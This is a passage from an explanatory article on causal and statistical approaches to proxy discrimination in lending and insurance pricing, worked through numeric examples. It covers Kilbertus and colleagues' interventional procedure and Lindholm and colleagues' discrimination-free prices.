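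The direction of the arrow has to come from knowledge of how people save and move house. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that methods for inferring graphs from data need experts' help, and that the experts may not agree. They may disagree about fairness as much as about causes. *Causal Humility* (2026) observes that a variable may be a legitimate mediator in one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

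### Demographic parity and proxy discrimination

The lender could try to avoid arguing about causes by requiring demographic parity, which means that predictions are independent of group membership. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can satisfy demographic parity and still discriminate by proxy, and that a model without proxy discrimination can still violate demographic parity.

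Their definition of proxy discrimination is statistical. It compares two insurers whose customers differ only in how the protected attribute is associated with the other features. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it charges a person with given features the same price at both. They prefer this to a causal definition partly because the correlations in an insurer's data often reflect who happened to buy its policies.

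In one example, an insurer's prices fail demographic parity without any proxy discrimination. The insurer prices by age, and its female customers are 35 on average and its male customers 45. A customer's expected claims, in suitable units, equal their age, and gender affects only how widely claims vary around that figure. The best price is the customer's age whether or not the insurer knows their gender, so the insurer gains nothing by inferring it. Men still pay 10 units more on average because they are older.

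Another of their examples satisfies demographic parity and has proxy discrimination. There are two features, X₁ and X₂, and the protected attribute A is again a number with mean 0. All three are normally distributed, each with variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. Expected claims are 2X₁ − 3A, so X₂ has no bearing on claims once X₁ and A are known. An insurer that doesn't have A will in effect estimate it from the features, and the best estimate is (X₁ + X₂)/3. Its price is therefore

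2X₁ − 3 × (X₁ + X₂)/3 = X₁ − X₂

X₁ and X₂ are equally correlated with A, so their difference is independent of A and the price satisfies demographic parity. But the formula uses X₂ only as evidence about A. Two customers with the same X₁ pay different prices solely because their X₂ values lead to different inferences about A.

The same conflict appears with the causal definition. Suppose the lender subtracts some multiple of the neighbourhood score from savings and uses the result as its prediction. The table gives the change in R per unit of P or A.

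| Predictor | Effect of do(P) | Observed slope on P | Average gap by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = X | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| R = X − 0.5P | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R = X − P | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R = X − 1.5P | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each column is zero in a different row. X − 0.5P has no proxy discrimination, but it leaves a gap between groups because group membership also affects savings directly. X − 1.5P equals N_X − N_P, which is independent of A, so it satisfies demographic parity. To achieve this, the lender penalizes people for living in high-scoring neighbourhoods, and the penalty is twice as large as the reward they get under R = X.

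An insurer can use the protected attribute A directly in its pricing formula and still pass group-level tests. Lindholm and colleagues construct a price proportional to X − A that satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires that A add no information about Y once the price is known. Subtracting A removes exactly the part of X that was correlated with it.

Lindholm and colleagues also object that whether an insurer satisfies demographic parity depends on who its customers are. Two companies could use the same pricing formula for the same product, and only one might satisfy the criterion. If a regulator required both to satisfy it, they might have to treat the same feature differently, which would be hard to explain to customers. Lindholm and colleagues therefore think demographic parity is generally not a reasonable requirement for insurance.

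They still recommend monitoring the gaps between groups. A car insurer with detailed tracking data might find that race no longer improves its predictions. Its prices would then have no proxy discrimination under the statistical definition. But if the data include night-time driving, and one group drives at night more often because of where its members have historically been able to live and work, the prices will still reflect that history.

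## Defining and removing a proxy's effect by intervention

In the lending example, subtracting half the neighbourhood score from savings stopped the prediction from responding to neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues offer a general procedure for finding such corrections, provided someone can write down the causal graph and its equations. They begin with two definitions, one about arrows in the graph and one about effects.

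A variable that isn't itself a proxy exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path leads to it from the protected attribute A through a proxy. In the lending graph, savings exhibit it because of the path A → P → X, and so does any prediction that uses savings or the neighbourhood score. Anyone with the graph can check this without knowing the coefficients.

The discrimination is only "potential" because effects along different paths can cancel. In R = X − 0.5P, raising the neighbourhood score P by one unit raises savings X by 0.5, which raises the prediction R by 0.5 along P → X → R. It also lowers the prediction by 0.5 along P → R, the arrow that the subtraction adds. Both paths are in the graph, but their combined effect is zero.

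Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define proxy discrimination itself by an intervention. A predictor exhibits none if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The two distributions must match in spread and shape as well as in average.

To rule out even potential proxy discrimination, a lender would have to drop every feature that the proxy affects. In the example, those are savings and the neighbourhood score, so the lender would have nothing left to predict from. Under the interventional definition, the lender can keep savings if they cancel the part that comes from neighbourhood.

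Because the definition compares whole populations, it can miss unequal treatment within them. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Capuchin* with a college-admissions example in which effects cancel across departments. Suppose two departments have the same number of applicants. One admits 30% of applicants marked "man" on the form and 10% of those marked "woman", and the other does the reverse. The overall admission rate is 20% whether every form is set to "man" or every form is set to "woman". Under the definition, there is no discrimination, although both departments decide by gender.

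### Why the intervention is on the proxy

Researchers can change the name on an application but not the applicant's race. The doctoral thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) cites a randomized study in which applications with typically White-sounding names got considerably higher callback rates than those with African-American-sounding names. Such an experiment measures how employers respond to a name, but not the discrimination that applicants faced earlier in life, which may have affected the rest of the application.

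Working with proxies also makes practical sense because companies often have only an imperfect measurement of the protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore think it prudent to distinguish the underlying characteristic from its recorded value.

Intervening on P removes the arrow A → P and leaves every other effect of A in place, in keeping with the benevolent viewpoint. Kilbertus and colleagues defend that viewpoint by arguing that group membership can influence people's lives in complex ways, and that allowing only a few designated features may be too restrictive.

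Kilbertus illustrates the opposite, skeptic viewpoint with an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but needs staff with certain language skills. Country of origin often influences which languages people speak, so under the skeptic viewpoint the employer can use language skills only if someone declares them a resolving variable. Under the benevolent viewpoint, the employer can use them unless someone labels them a proxy.

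The choice of viewpoint matters most for paths nobody has considered, which the benevolent viewpoint leaves in the model and the skeptic viewpoint treats as discrimination.

### When deleting the proxy is enough

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if no directed path leads from the proxy P to any feature, leaving P out of the model avoids proxy discrimination (Proposition 1). The prediction is then a function of the features alone, and setting P to a different value changes none of them, so it can't change the prediction.

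Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hiring example that meets this condition. Gender influences a candidate's hobby and education, and the employer considers both. The hobby is a proxy because mechanical hobbies are more common among men and have no bearing on the job. In their graph, hobbies don't affect education, so the employer can simply ignore the hobby.

The lending example fails the condition because neighbourhood affects savings, so deleting the neighbourhood score leaves that effect in R = X. The lender has to put the score back into the model to remove the effect.

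Even where Proposition 1 applies, the remaining features can reveal the group. If neighbourhood had no effect on savings, the equation for savings would be X = A + N_X. The predictor R = X would then have no proxy discrimination, although savings would still be strong evidence of group membership.

### The four steps

Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate their procedure with the linear graph behind the lending example:

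- P = α_P A + N_P
- X = α_X A + βP + N_X
- R = λ_P P + λ_X X

In the lending example, α_P and α_X are both 1 and β is 0.5. The first two equations describe the world, and the lender can't change them. The lender chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X in the third.

1. **Intervene on the proxy.** Replace the equation for P with P = p. Savings become α_X A + βp + N_X.

2. **Substitute until only root variables remain.** A root variable has no arrows into it. After the intervention, the roots are A, N_X and the fixed value p. Substituting the equation for savings into the equation for R and collecting the terms in p gives

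   R = (λ_P + βλ_X)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X)

3. **Require the distribution of R to be the same for every p.** The second term doesn't contain p. The first shifts every prediction by the same amount, and that amount depends on p unless its coefficient is zero. So λ_P + βλ_X = 0, or

   λ_P = −βλ_X

4. **Fit the model under this constraint.** Substituting for λ_P leaves one free weight, which the lender chooses for accuracy:

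   R = λ_X(X − βP)

The constraint doesn't include the coefficient α_P, so it is the same however strongly group membership determines where people live. The lender needs only β, the effect of neighbourhood on savings, though estimating β may require data on A.

### What the lender ends up with

With β = 0.5, the lender's only input is X − 0.5P, which equals A + N_X. These are the applicant's savings adjusted for neighbourhood. Adjusted savings have a variance of 2, and their covariance with repayment is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The best weight is therefore 2.5/2 = 1.25, and the predictor is

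R = 1.25(X − 0.5P) = 1.25A + 1.25N_X

The applicant from the first section has a neighbourhood score of 1.4 and savings of 1.5. Their adjusted savings are 0.8, so the lender predicts 1. If they had to live somewhere with a score of 0.4, their savings would fall to 1, but their adjusted savings and the prediction would stay the same.

The constraint reduces accuracy only slightly here. The constrained predictor explains 3.125 of the 3.5 variance in savings, or about 89%. But the constraint also reduces the gap between the groups only slightly. The average prediction now changes by 1.25 for each unit of A, down from 1.5, so the average gap between groups with A = +1 and A = −1 falls from 3 to 2.5. The remaining gap comes from A → X, which the procedure was not meant to remove.

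The gap falls further, from 1.5 to 1, if the lender uses X − 0.5P with a weight of 1, because this removes the 0.5 contributed by the path through neighbourhood. Refitting the model undoes half of this reduction. The subtraction removed information about repayment, and group membership predicts some of that information because it affects where people live. Adjusted savings are evidence of group membership, so the refitted model gives them extra weight.

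This is the omitted-variable bias from earlier. A model with both adjusted savings and A would give them weights of 1 and 0.5. Leaving out A adds 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 to the weight on adjusted savings. The lender has removed the effect of neighbourhood but, by refitting, has started to use savings as a stand-in for the group, which R = X didn't do. The constraint allows any value of λ_X, so a lender who objects to this can keep the weight at 1 and accept slightly larger errors.

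The table compares these predictors with one that also uses A. The last column gives the share of the variance in savings that each predictor accounts for.

| Predictor | Effect of do(P) | Average gap by A | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = X | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| R = 1.25(X − 0.5P) | 0 | 1.25 | 89% |
| R = X − 0.5P | 0 | 1 | 86% |
| R = X − 0.5P + 0.5A | 0 | 1.5 | 93% |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% |

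The predictor that uses A has no proxy discrimination either, even though it gives one group a bonus and the other a penalty. Changing someone's neighbourhood doesn't change their group, so the definition doesn't rule out using A directly. A ban on using A has to come from elsewhere, such as lending law. The gap returns to 1.5 because the lender now uses the group to estimate the neighbourhood effect that it subtracted.

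### When the effect can be cancelled

In the third step, the lender could separate the neighbourhood score from everything else in the prediction and cancel it. Kilbertus and colleagues call a set of structural equations and candidate predictors *expressible* if this separation is possible. More exactly, substituting the root variables into a predictor must give another predictor of the same kind, with P as one input and the remaining roots as the others. In the linear example, the rewritten predictor puts weight λ_P + βλ_X on p and weight λ_X on α_X A + N_X.

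The candidates must also include a predictor that ignores its input P. In the linear example, this means the weight on p can be zero. Under these two conditions, the procedure returns a predictor without proxy discrimination that can still use features the proxy affects (Proposition 2).

A proxy's effect can also be removed from some nonlinear models. Kilbertus points out that if the proxy multiplies everything else and is never zero, the modeller can divide by it. Suppose savings X equal P × (A + N_X), where the neighbourhood score P is always positive. A higher score then magnifies the differences between people. Dividing savings by the score removes its influence, but no weighted sum of P and X does, because adding a multiple of P shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. Whether a problem is expressible therefore depends on both how savings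 are determined and which predictors the lender is willing to consider.

Kilbertus also gives a case with no obvious solution. If the proxy P enters the prediction through an expression such as sin(e^(X₁P)), where X₁ is another feature, it isn't clear how giving the model P as a separate input would help cancel P's effect.

Theorem 2 covers features to which the proxy adds a fixed amount per unit:

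X = g + μP

Here μ is a number, and g can be any function of the other root variables. The theorem says that any predictor of the form

R = r(X − E[X | do(P)])

has no proxy discrimination, whatever the function r. Under do(P = p), the average of X is μp plus a constant. Subtracting this average from X leaves g minus the constant, which doesn't contain p, so no function of it can depend on p either.

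The lender could therefore feed adjusted savings into a neural network, or approve everyone above a cut-off, without bringing the neighbourhood effect back. Group membership can affect savings in a complicated way, since g can be any function. The proof also works if the effect of P is nonlinear, as long as each value of P adds the same amount to everyone's savings.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the proxy's overall influence inside the predictor is also additive and linear, and R is a smooth function of the result that either always rises or always falls, then every predictor without proxy discrimination has the form given in Theorem 2. To avoid proxy discrimination, a lender who uses a weighted sum of P and X must therefore use a multiple of X − 0.5P.

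The additive assumption fails if neighbourhood affects the groups differently. Suppose an extra unit of neighbourhood score raises savings by 0.7 in the group with A = +1, perhaps because local employers prefer to hire its members, and by 0.3 in the group with A = −1. The average effect is still 0.5 if the groups are equally large. But after the lender subtracts 0.5P, an extra unit raises adjusted savings by 0.2 in the first group and lowers them by 0.2 in the second. To remove both effects, the lender would have to subtract 0.7P for the first group and 0.3P for the second, so the predictor would need A as an input.

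### Two variants of the definition

Kilbertus and colleagues also define a weaker version called proxy discrimination in expectation. A predictor avoids it if the average prediction, E[R | do(P = p)], is the same for every p. In the example where neighbourhood affects the groups differently, the effects of +0.2 and −0.2 average to zero, so the lender's predictor passes this test. It fails the main definition because raising everyone's neighbourhood score moves the two groups' predictions apart.

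The other variant concerns people with the same features. A predictor exhibits no individual proxy discrimination if, for every x and all p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p), X = x) = Pr(R | do(P = p′), X = x)

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) includes both variants in its catalogue of fairness definitions, but in the lending example the individual variant conflicts with the main definition. Suppose two applicants each have savings of 1.5. Only savings affect repayment in this example, so they are equally likely to repay. One has a neighbourhood score of 1.4 and the other 0.4, so the predictor 1.25(X − 0.5P) gives 1 for the first and 1.625 for the second.

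The individual variant rules this out. Once savings are fixed at x, the prediction is λ_P p + λ_X x, which is the same for every p only if λ_P = 0. The main definition requires λ_P = −0.5λ_X, so a model can satisfy both only if λ_X is also zero, and the lender must then make the same prediction for everyone. If neighbourhood had no effect on savings, the definitions would not conflict, because both would require λ_P = 0.

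Deleting the neighbourhood score satisfies the individual variant, and subtracting half of it satisfies the main definition. Deletion is the better remedy if people object that the lender treats applicants with equal savings differently because of their address. It doesn't help if they object that living in a poor district has kept their savings low and the lender now counts this against them. Correcting for that requires the subtraction.

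"Individual" is a slightly misleading name for this variant, because it can compare different people. The applicant with the lower neighbourhood score reached the same savings with less help from the neighbourhood, so the two applicants must differ in group membership or in the other causes of savings. Kilbertus and colleagues note that the comparison can involve people with such unobserved differences. What would have happened to one particular person is a different kind of causal question, which requires a counterfactual.

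### Why removing unresolved discrimination needs the protected attribute

Now suppose everyone accepts neighbourhood as a resolving variable, so the lender may let group membership affect predictions through it. The lender then has to remove only the effect along A → X → R. Kilbertus and colleagues try to adapt their procedure to this problem and find it no longer works without A.

They first replace each person's neighbourhood score with a random draw from the overall distribution of scores. The scores keep their usual spread but no longer have any connection with the group. Writing p for the random score, the prediction in the lending example becomes

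R = (λ_P + 0.5λ_X)p + λ_X A + λ_X N_X

This time the distribution of R must not depend on A. The term λ_X A disappears only if λ_X = 0, so the lender has to stop using savings. The best remaining predictor is R = P, with an average squared error of 1.5, excluding error from luck in repayment. This also removes the path A → P → X → R, which was acceptable because it passes through neighbourhood.

If the lender can use A, it can add a term λ_A A to the prediction and set λ_A = −λ_X. This cancels the unwanted effect and keeps savings in the model. The best predictor is then R = X + 0.5P − A, and the error falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

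A predictor can cancel a variable's influence on the other features only if it takes that variable as an input. Removing proxy discrimination this way requires the proxy P, which the lender can usually use. Removing unresolved discrimination requires the protected attribute A. US lending rules bar race from credit-scoring models, so a lender there couldn't use race as an input even to remove its effect.

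### Later methods

Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments, which they considered beyond the scope of their paper. Their procedure requires knowing the structural equations, and Salimi and colleagues object that assuming such detailed knowledge is unrealistic.

Salimi and colleagues change the training data instead. The user of their system, Capuchin, only has to specify which variables are admissible, meaning that the protected attribute may influence the outcome through them. Capuchin then adds and deletes records until the data no longer show an influence through the other variables. On the Adult income dataset, the most flexible version removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

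Most of the other extensions train a flexible model with a penalty for unwanted effects. Training searches for weights that make the penalty small, so the modeller doesn't have to solve for a constraint such as λ_P = −βλ_X. This avoids the expressibility problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the effect is exactly zero.

Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, developed a penalty close to the original procedure. An expert states what effect an input should have on the output, such as zero or always positive. During training, the penalty is larger the further the slope of the network's output is from the stated effect. The expert can specify an input's direct effect or its total effect, which includes effects through other features.

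In the lending example, the total effect of the neighbourhood score has a slope of λ_P + 0.5λ_X. Setting this slope to zero gives the same constraint as the four-step procedure. However, the method targets proxy discrimination in expectation, meaning on average, so it could miss effects that cancel between groups.

Kancheti and colleagues tested their method on twelve datasets and found that it brought the learned effects closer to the stated ones without reducing accuracy. Fairness constraints may reduce accuracy more than these tests showed. A network should lose little accuracy when the expert's statement is true, but the lender asks for a neighbourhood effect of zero knowing that the real effect is 0.5.

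Two other methods penalize effects of the protected attribute itself. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the distribution of predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) while holding the admissible features fixed. This is close to the skeptic viewpoint, because every effect of A counts as unfair unless it passes through an admissible feature. The two distributions match exactly if the model uses only admissible features and features that A doesn't affect, but Zuo and colleagues find that this restriction makes the model notably less accurate. They therefore let the model use all features and add the difference between the two distributions to its training error. The weight on this difference sets the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

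*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses the same standard but requires much less knowledge of the graph. The user sorts the variables into clusters, such as medical results or physical test scores, and the method needs causal arrows only between clusters. Several graphs may fit the data, so the method penalizes the largest unfairness that any of them implies. In tests on synthetic and real data, it balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods. A similar penalty could target proxy discrimination directly by comparing do(P = p) with do(P = p′).

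In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) deal with continuous protected attributes, such as age. Comparing every pair of ages would take many calculations, so they use derivatives, which give the effect of a very small change. Multiplying the derivatives along a path gives the effect through that path, as multiplying coefficients does in a linear model.

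A stricter rule requires the effect along each forbidden path to be zero, so effects along different paths can't offset each other. In R = X − 0.5P, the effect along A → P → X → R is 0.5 and the effect along A → P → R is −0.5. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this predictor because the effects sum to zero, but the stricter rule rejects it because neither effect is zero. To comply, the lender would have to replace savings (X) with a new variable that doesn't respond to neighbourhood (P) and build the model on that.

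Edström and colleagues also require the predictor to reproduce the real effects along allowed paths. In the lending example, one more unit of savings raises repayment by one unit, so the weight on savings should be 1, which would rule out the 1.25 that the lender got by refitting. When no predictor meets both requirements, their algorithm lets the user trade one against the other. In their experiments with neural networks, the algorithm did better than earlier methods when the comparison took allowed effects into account.

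Lenders can also adjust a proxy without a causal graph. In Sharma's example, the length of an applicant's credit history helps to predict repayment but can also reveal age. Trimming its values might hide age while keeping some of the useful information. Sharma's method generalizes this by adding a correction to the proxy, calculated from the applicant's other features. The correction is trained so that no range of adjusted values contains too high a share of one group. The method needs the protected attribute for training but not for predictions. On synthetic and public datasets, models predicted better with the adjusted feature than with the feature removed.

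Sharma measures how well a feature predicts group membership, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues measure the feature's effect on the model's prediction. In the lending example, the neighbourhood score explains 50% of the variance in group membership and savings explain 64%, so a test of how well features predict the group would probably flag savings first. Adjusting only the neighbourhood score would leave its effect on savings in place, so the score would still influence a lender's repayment predictions if they were based on savings.

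## Training with the protected attribute and averaging it out

A lender can stop the neighbourhood score from standing in for group membership by recording past borrowers' groups and training the model with them. It then averages group membership out of the predictions. Suppose again that the lender can't see savings and has only the neighbourhood score P. A model trained on P and A predicts A + 0.5P. Since A has mean 0, averaging over everyone's values of A leaves

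R = 0.5P

The unaware predictor was R = P. With A in the model, P no longer acts as a proxy for the group, so its weight reflects only its own link to repayment. The lender needs to know each past borrower's group to train the model, but doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

Pope and Sydnor proposed this method in 2011 and illustrated it with employment profiling data. Excluding error due to luck in repayment, its average squared error in the lending example is 2, compared with 1.5 for the unaware predictor and 3.5 if the lender deletes the neighbourhood score.

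Lindholm and colleagues extended the method to any kind of model and supplied the probability theory behind it. X here again stands for every input except A. The insurer first estimates E[Y | X, A], the expected claims of people with given features in a given group. The discrimination-free price is then

Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] × Pr*(a)

where the weights Pr*(a) add up to 1 and are the same for every customer. The unaware price averages the same group-specific predictions, but with the weights Pr(A = a | X = x), which change from customer to customer according to what the features reveal about the group.

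The insurer can choose almost any fixed weights. Each group's share of all customers is the natural choice, but an insurer could also put all the weight on one group, for example by charging everyone as if they were women. Whatever the weights, the price for given features lies between the lowest and the highest group-specific price for those features.

Averaging can only remove the effect that the fitted model attributes to A. Many machine-learning methods penalize complexity, which can shrink the weight on A and shift some of its effect onto correlated features. In the extreme case, a model that ignores A gives the unaware price even after averaging. Lindholm and colleagues say that a price remains discrimination-free "within the selected model" despite estimation error, but the price can still discriminate by proxy if that model attributes some of the group's effect to correlated features.

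### The corrected smoker rates

In the smoker example, women are 264 of the 589 customers, or 44.8%. The insurer now applies this share to smokers and non-smokers alike:

- Smokers: 0.448 × 0.241 + 0.552 × 0.167 = 0.200
- Non-smokers: 0.448 × 0.214 + 0.552 × 0.159 = 0.184

The unaware rates were 0.229 and 0.176, so the extra charge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016. The 0.016 is an average of the 0.027 difference among women and the 0.007 difference among men.

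At these rates the insurer collects enough for only 110.77 claims, but customers made 112. In effect, it prices as if about 63 women had moved from the smokers to the non-smokers and 63 men had moved the other way. Replacing a woman with a man lowers expected claims by 0.074 among smokers, but replacing a man with a woman raises them by only 0.054 among non-smokers. Each swap therefore lowers the expected total by about 0.02 claims, which adds up to the shortfall of 1.23. There would be no shortfall if the difference between women and men were the same among smokers as among non-smokers.

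Lindholm and colleagues offer several repairs. The insurer can raise the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%, which brings the total back to 112. It can also add the same amount to every price, or raise all prices by the same percentage. In this example, all three repairs give 0.202 for smokers and 0.186 for non-smokers.

They can differ more in other portfolios. If the averaged prices bring in too much money, subtracting a flat amount may push some of them below zero. When the protected attribute has many values, many sets of weights give the right total, and Lindholm and colleagues suggest the set closest to the groups' actual shares. If the insurer would otherwise undercharge, these weights add most to the prices of customers whose expected claims depend most on the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues also note that a shortfall needn't matter much in practice, since insurers mainly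 care about how prices compare with one another.

Women's share of the cost falls from 47.8% under the unaware price to 45.7% under the discrimination-free price. If the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped, the same correction would favour men. Lindholm and colleagues say that their method doesn't reflect historical or current injustices or try to correct for them.

Charging women and men the same price also makes some customers subsidize others. Men who smoke, for example, still pay for 0.200 claims but make 0.167. Lindholm and colleagues warn that such subsidies can lead to adverse selection, in which overcharged customers leave and those who cost more to insure stay.

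### When the price is a causal effect

The corrected smoker rates use the same arithmetic as the teacher-firing example. If A is the only confounder of X and Y, and the weights are the groups' shares of all customers, the discrimination-free price equals

E[Y | do(X = x)]

The graph for this case has the arrows A → X, A → Y and X → Y. Setting X by intervention removes A → X, so the mix of groups stays the same whatever value X takes. In the lending example, setting everyone's neighbourhood score to p makes average repayment 0.5p, which matches R = 0.5P.

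*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) simulates customers whose true costs are known. Smoking adds 100 to a customer's expected cost. Being a woman adds 120, or 320 if she is between 20 and 40. Women are 80% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers, and age is unrelated to gender or smoking. Under the unaware price, smokers therefore pay 100 + 120 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 160 more than non-smokers of the same age, or 260 more if they are between 20 and 40. Averaging over gender brings the difference back to 100 at every age.

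The causal reading fails if something else affects both the features and the claims. For example, if stress leads people to smoke and also makes them ill, the corrected difference between smokers and non-smokers will include some of the effect of stress. Strictly speaking, the reading also fails once the insurer changes the weight on women to 48.3% to balance its books, because women are not 48.3% of its customers.

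Lindholm and colleagues find the causal assumptions reasonable for insurance, but their definition of indirect discrimination doesn't depend on them. By their definition, a price avoids indirect discrimination if it equals expected claims in a hypothetical population where the features X and the group A are independent. Claims in that population depend on X and A just as they do in the real data. Averaging with fixed weights produces such a price. If stress is a hidden confounder, smokers' prices partly reflect the effect of stress, but they still don't reflect the fact that most smokers are women.

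The statistical definition is also easier to apply. Car insurers that sell directly to customers typically use more than 50 features, and Lindholm and colleagues point out that building and checking a causal graph with that many features could be difficult.

### Combinations that never occur

To average over gender, the insurer needs an estimate of what each customer would cost as a woman and as a man. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, this fails because the insurer records education and one possible entry is "girls' college degree". No man has this degree, so the data provide no way to estimate the expected claims of men with it, and the average is undefined.

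The insurer could put all the weight on women, since women also hold every other type of degree. But this fails too if some customers have a degree from a boys' college, which no women hold, and then no set of fixed weights works for everyone. The insurer can then drop the education feature, or assume that the percentage difference between women and men is the same for every type of degree. It can't confirm this assumption from the data, because the data include no men from girls' colleges.

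A fitted model will usually produce a number even for a combination absent from its training data, so software may give no warning of the problem. Averaging over A with the groups' actual shares is the same calculation as a partial dependence plot, a common way to show how a model's output varies with chosen inputs. *When algorithms set your premium* (Huang, 2026) describes statistician Giles Hooker's demonstration that a firm could rig an audit based on such plots. The firm changes its model's output only for combinations that never appear in real data, so the plot looks fair and no actual customer's price changes.

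Combinations that are merely rare make the average unreliable. In the smoker example, only 24 men smoke, and they made 4 claims, but their claim rate gets 55% of the weight in every smoker's price. One more claim from this group would raise the corrected smoker rate from 0.200 to 0.223, while the unaware rate would rise only from 0.229 to 0.236.

### Proxy effects that averaging leaves in place

If the lender can see savings as well as the neighbourhood score, a model trained on P, X and A predicts X, because only savings matter for predicting repayment. Averaging over A then changes nothing, and the method returns R = X. This predictor still changes by 0.5 for each unit change in P under do(P), which is proxy discrimination by Kilbertus and colleagues' definition.

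The discrimination-free price, interpreted causally, predicts what would happen to the outcome if someone set the features. Kilbertus and colleagues instead require that the prediction not change if someone set the proxy. If neighbourhood is a proxy but also affects repayment, it should affect the price under the first definition but not under the second.

The table shows the result of averaging for three sets of inputs. The last two columns describe the averaged predictor.

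| Inputs besides A | Unaware predictor | After averaging over A | Effect of do(P) | Average gap by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 0.5P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P and X | X | X | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| X − 0.5P | 1.25(X − 0.5P) | X − 0.5P | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the lender combines the two methods by training on adjusted savings and A, then averaging over A. This brings the weight on adjusted savings back from 1.25 to 1, so the combined predictor doesn't respond to neighbourhood or use savings to infer the group.

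Averaging out race is enough for a lender who only wants to avoid inferring race from an address, but a lender who thinks living in a poor district shouldn't count against an applicant at all also needs the subtraction.

### When the attribute is missing or noisy

Insurers often don't know their customers' protected characteristics, especially ethnicity, and may face legal limits on collecting or using them. They could estimate race from names and addresses, but according to Huang, Hooker and colleagues found that this adds bias to fairness assessments.

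*A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that an insurer can train on all its customers even if it has the protected attribute for only some of them. The network takes only the ordinary features as inputs and has a separate output for each group, which gives the expected claims of a customer with those features in that group. It also learns to predict the group of customers whose group is unknown, so their records can be used in training rather than discarded. The insurer then averages the outputs with fixed weights as before.

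On a synthetic insurance dataset with complete information, this network was about as accurate as a conventional one. When some customers' protected characteristics were missing, it did much better than a conventional network trained only on the complete records. The advantage held whether or not the information was missing at random, and it was greater when more was missing.

Zhang and colleagues consider an insurer that never sees the protected attribute. A trusted third party holds a version with noise added for privacy. The insurer sends its customers' features and claims to the third party, which trains the model and returns the prices. The insurer can transform the features before sending them, for example with its own neural network.

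The noise comes from randomized response, which records each person's true group with a known probability and otherwise records a different group chosen at random. No single record reveals anyone's group with certainty. But a model trained on these records underestimates the difference between groups, and features correlated with the group capture some of the rest of that difference.

Suppose two equally large groups average 0.24 and 0.16 claims per person, and each record shows the true group with probability 0.8. People recorded as members of the first group then average 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.224 claims. Those recorded in the second group average 0.176, so the difference has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.048. Anyone who knows the probability can reverse the mixing:

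4/3 × 0.224 − 1/3 × 0.176 = 0.24

Zhang and colleagues apply the same weights to the model's training errors. Each record counts 4/3 towards the model for its recorded group and −1/3 towards the model for the other group. On average, this gives the same training objective as using the true attribute.

Privacy increases the amount of data needed. If only 60% of the records are correct, the weights become 3 and −2, which magnifies chance variation in the claims. At 50%, the records contain no information about the group, so correction is impossible.

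The third party may not know how noisy the records are. Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise from an "anchor point", a set of features that reveals the group with certainty. If everyone with a girls' college degree is a woman but only 80% of them appear as women in the records, the records are right 80% of the time. The same feature that made averaging impossible for some customers thus lets the third party measure the noise. Zhang and colleagues also find that when the noise is heavy, underestimating the records' accuracy can do far more harm than overestimating it, because the weights become much too large.

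### A discrimination-insensitive premium

Insurers often charge the expected claims plus a margin for the risk of very large losses. In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) propose a different correction for such premiums. They require that the premium not change when the values of the protected attribute are stretched by a tiny percentage. To do this, they reweight the possible losses of customers with given features as little as possible, while keeping those customers' expected claims the same.

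The method keeps expected claims the same, which limits what it can do about proxies. If an insurer charges exactly the expected claims, the corrected premium for people with features x is still E[Y | X = x], the unaware price. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research.

They test the method on a simulated portfolio in which 40% of customers are women and men with the same features cost more. The premium is the expected loss plus 0.2 times the average of the worst 10% of losses. For most customers the corrected premium lies between the prices for women and for men. As a customer's measured riskiness rises, however, it approaches the men's price and then exceeds it, so the riskiest customers pay more than they would if the insurer priced openly by gender. Averaging with fixed weights can't produce this result. (Miao and Pesenti also plot a premium that they call discrimination-free,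 but they average it with the group shares among people with the same features, whereas Lindholm and colleagues use fixed weights.)

For a category such as gender, the method also depends on the arbitrary choice of numbers used to code it. Miao and Pesenti code women as −1 and men as +1, so stretching the values moves the two groups in opposite directions and the effects can cancel. If women were coded as 0 and men as 1, stretching would raise the men's expected losses and leave the women's unchanged, so no reweighting that gave both groups some weight could make the premium insensitive to the stretching.

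Suitable weights may also not exist when there are several protected attributes. In that case, Miao and Pesenti find weights for each attribute separately and combine them, which makes the premium only approximately insensitive.

### Fair costs and market prices

A discrimination-free price is an estimate of what a customer will cost. The price the customer sees also depends on the insurer's markup, which may be higher for people who are unlikely to shop around. Huang and Hooker argue that customers' responses to prices, and insurers' efforts to exploit those responses, can undo the fairness of a cost model.

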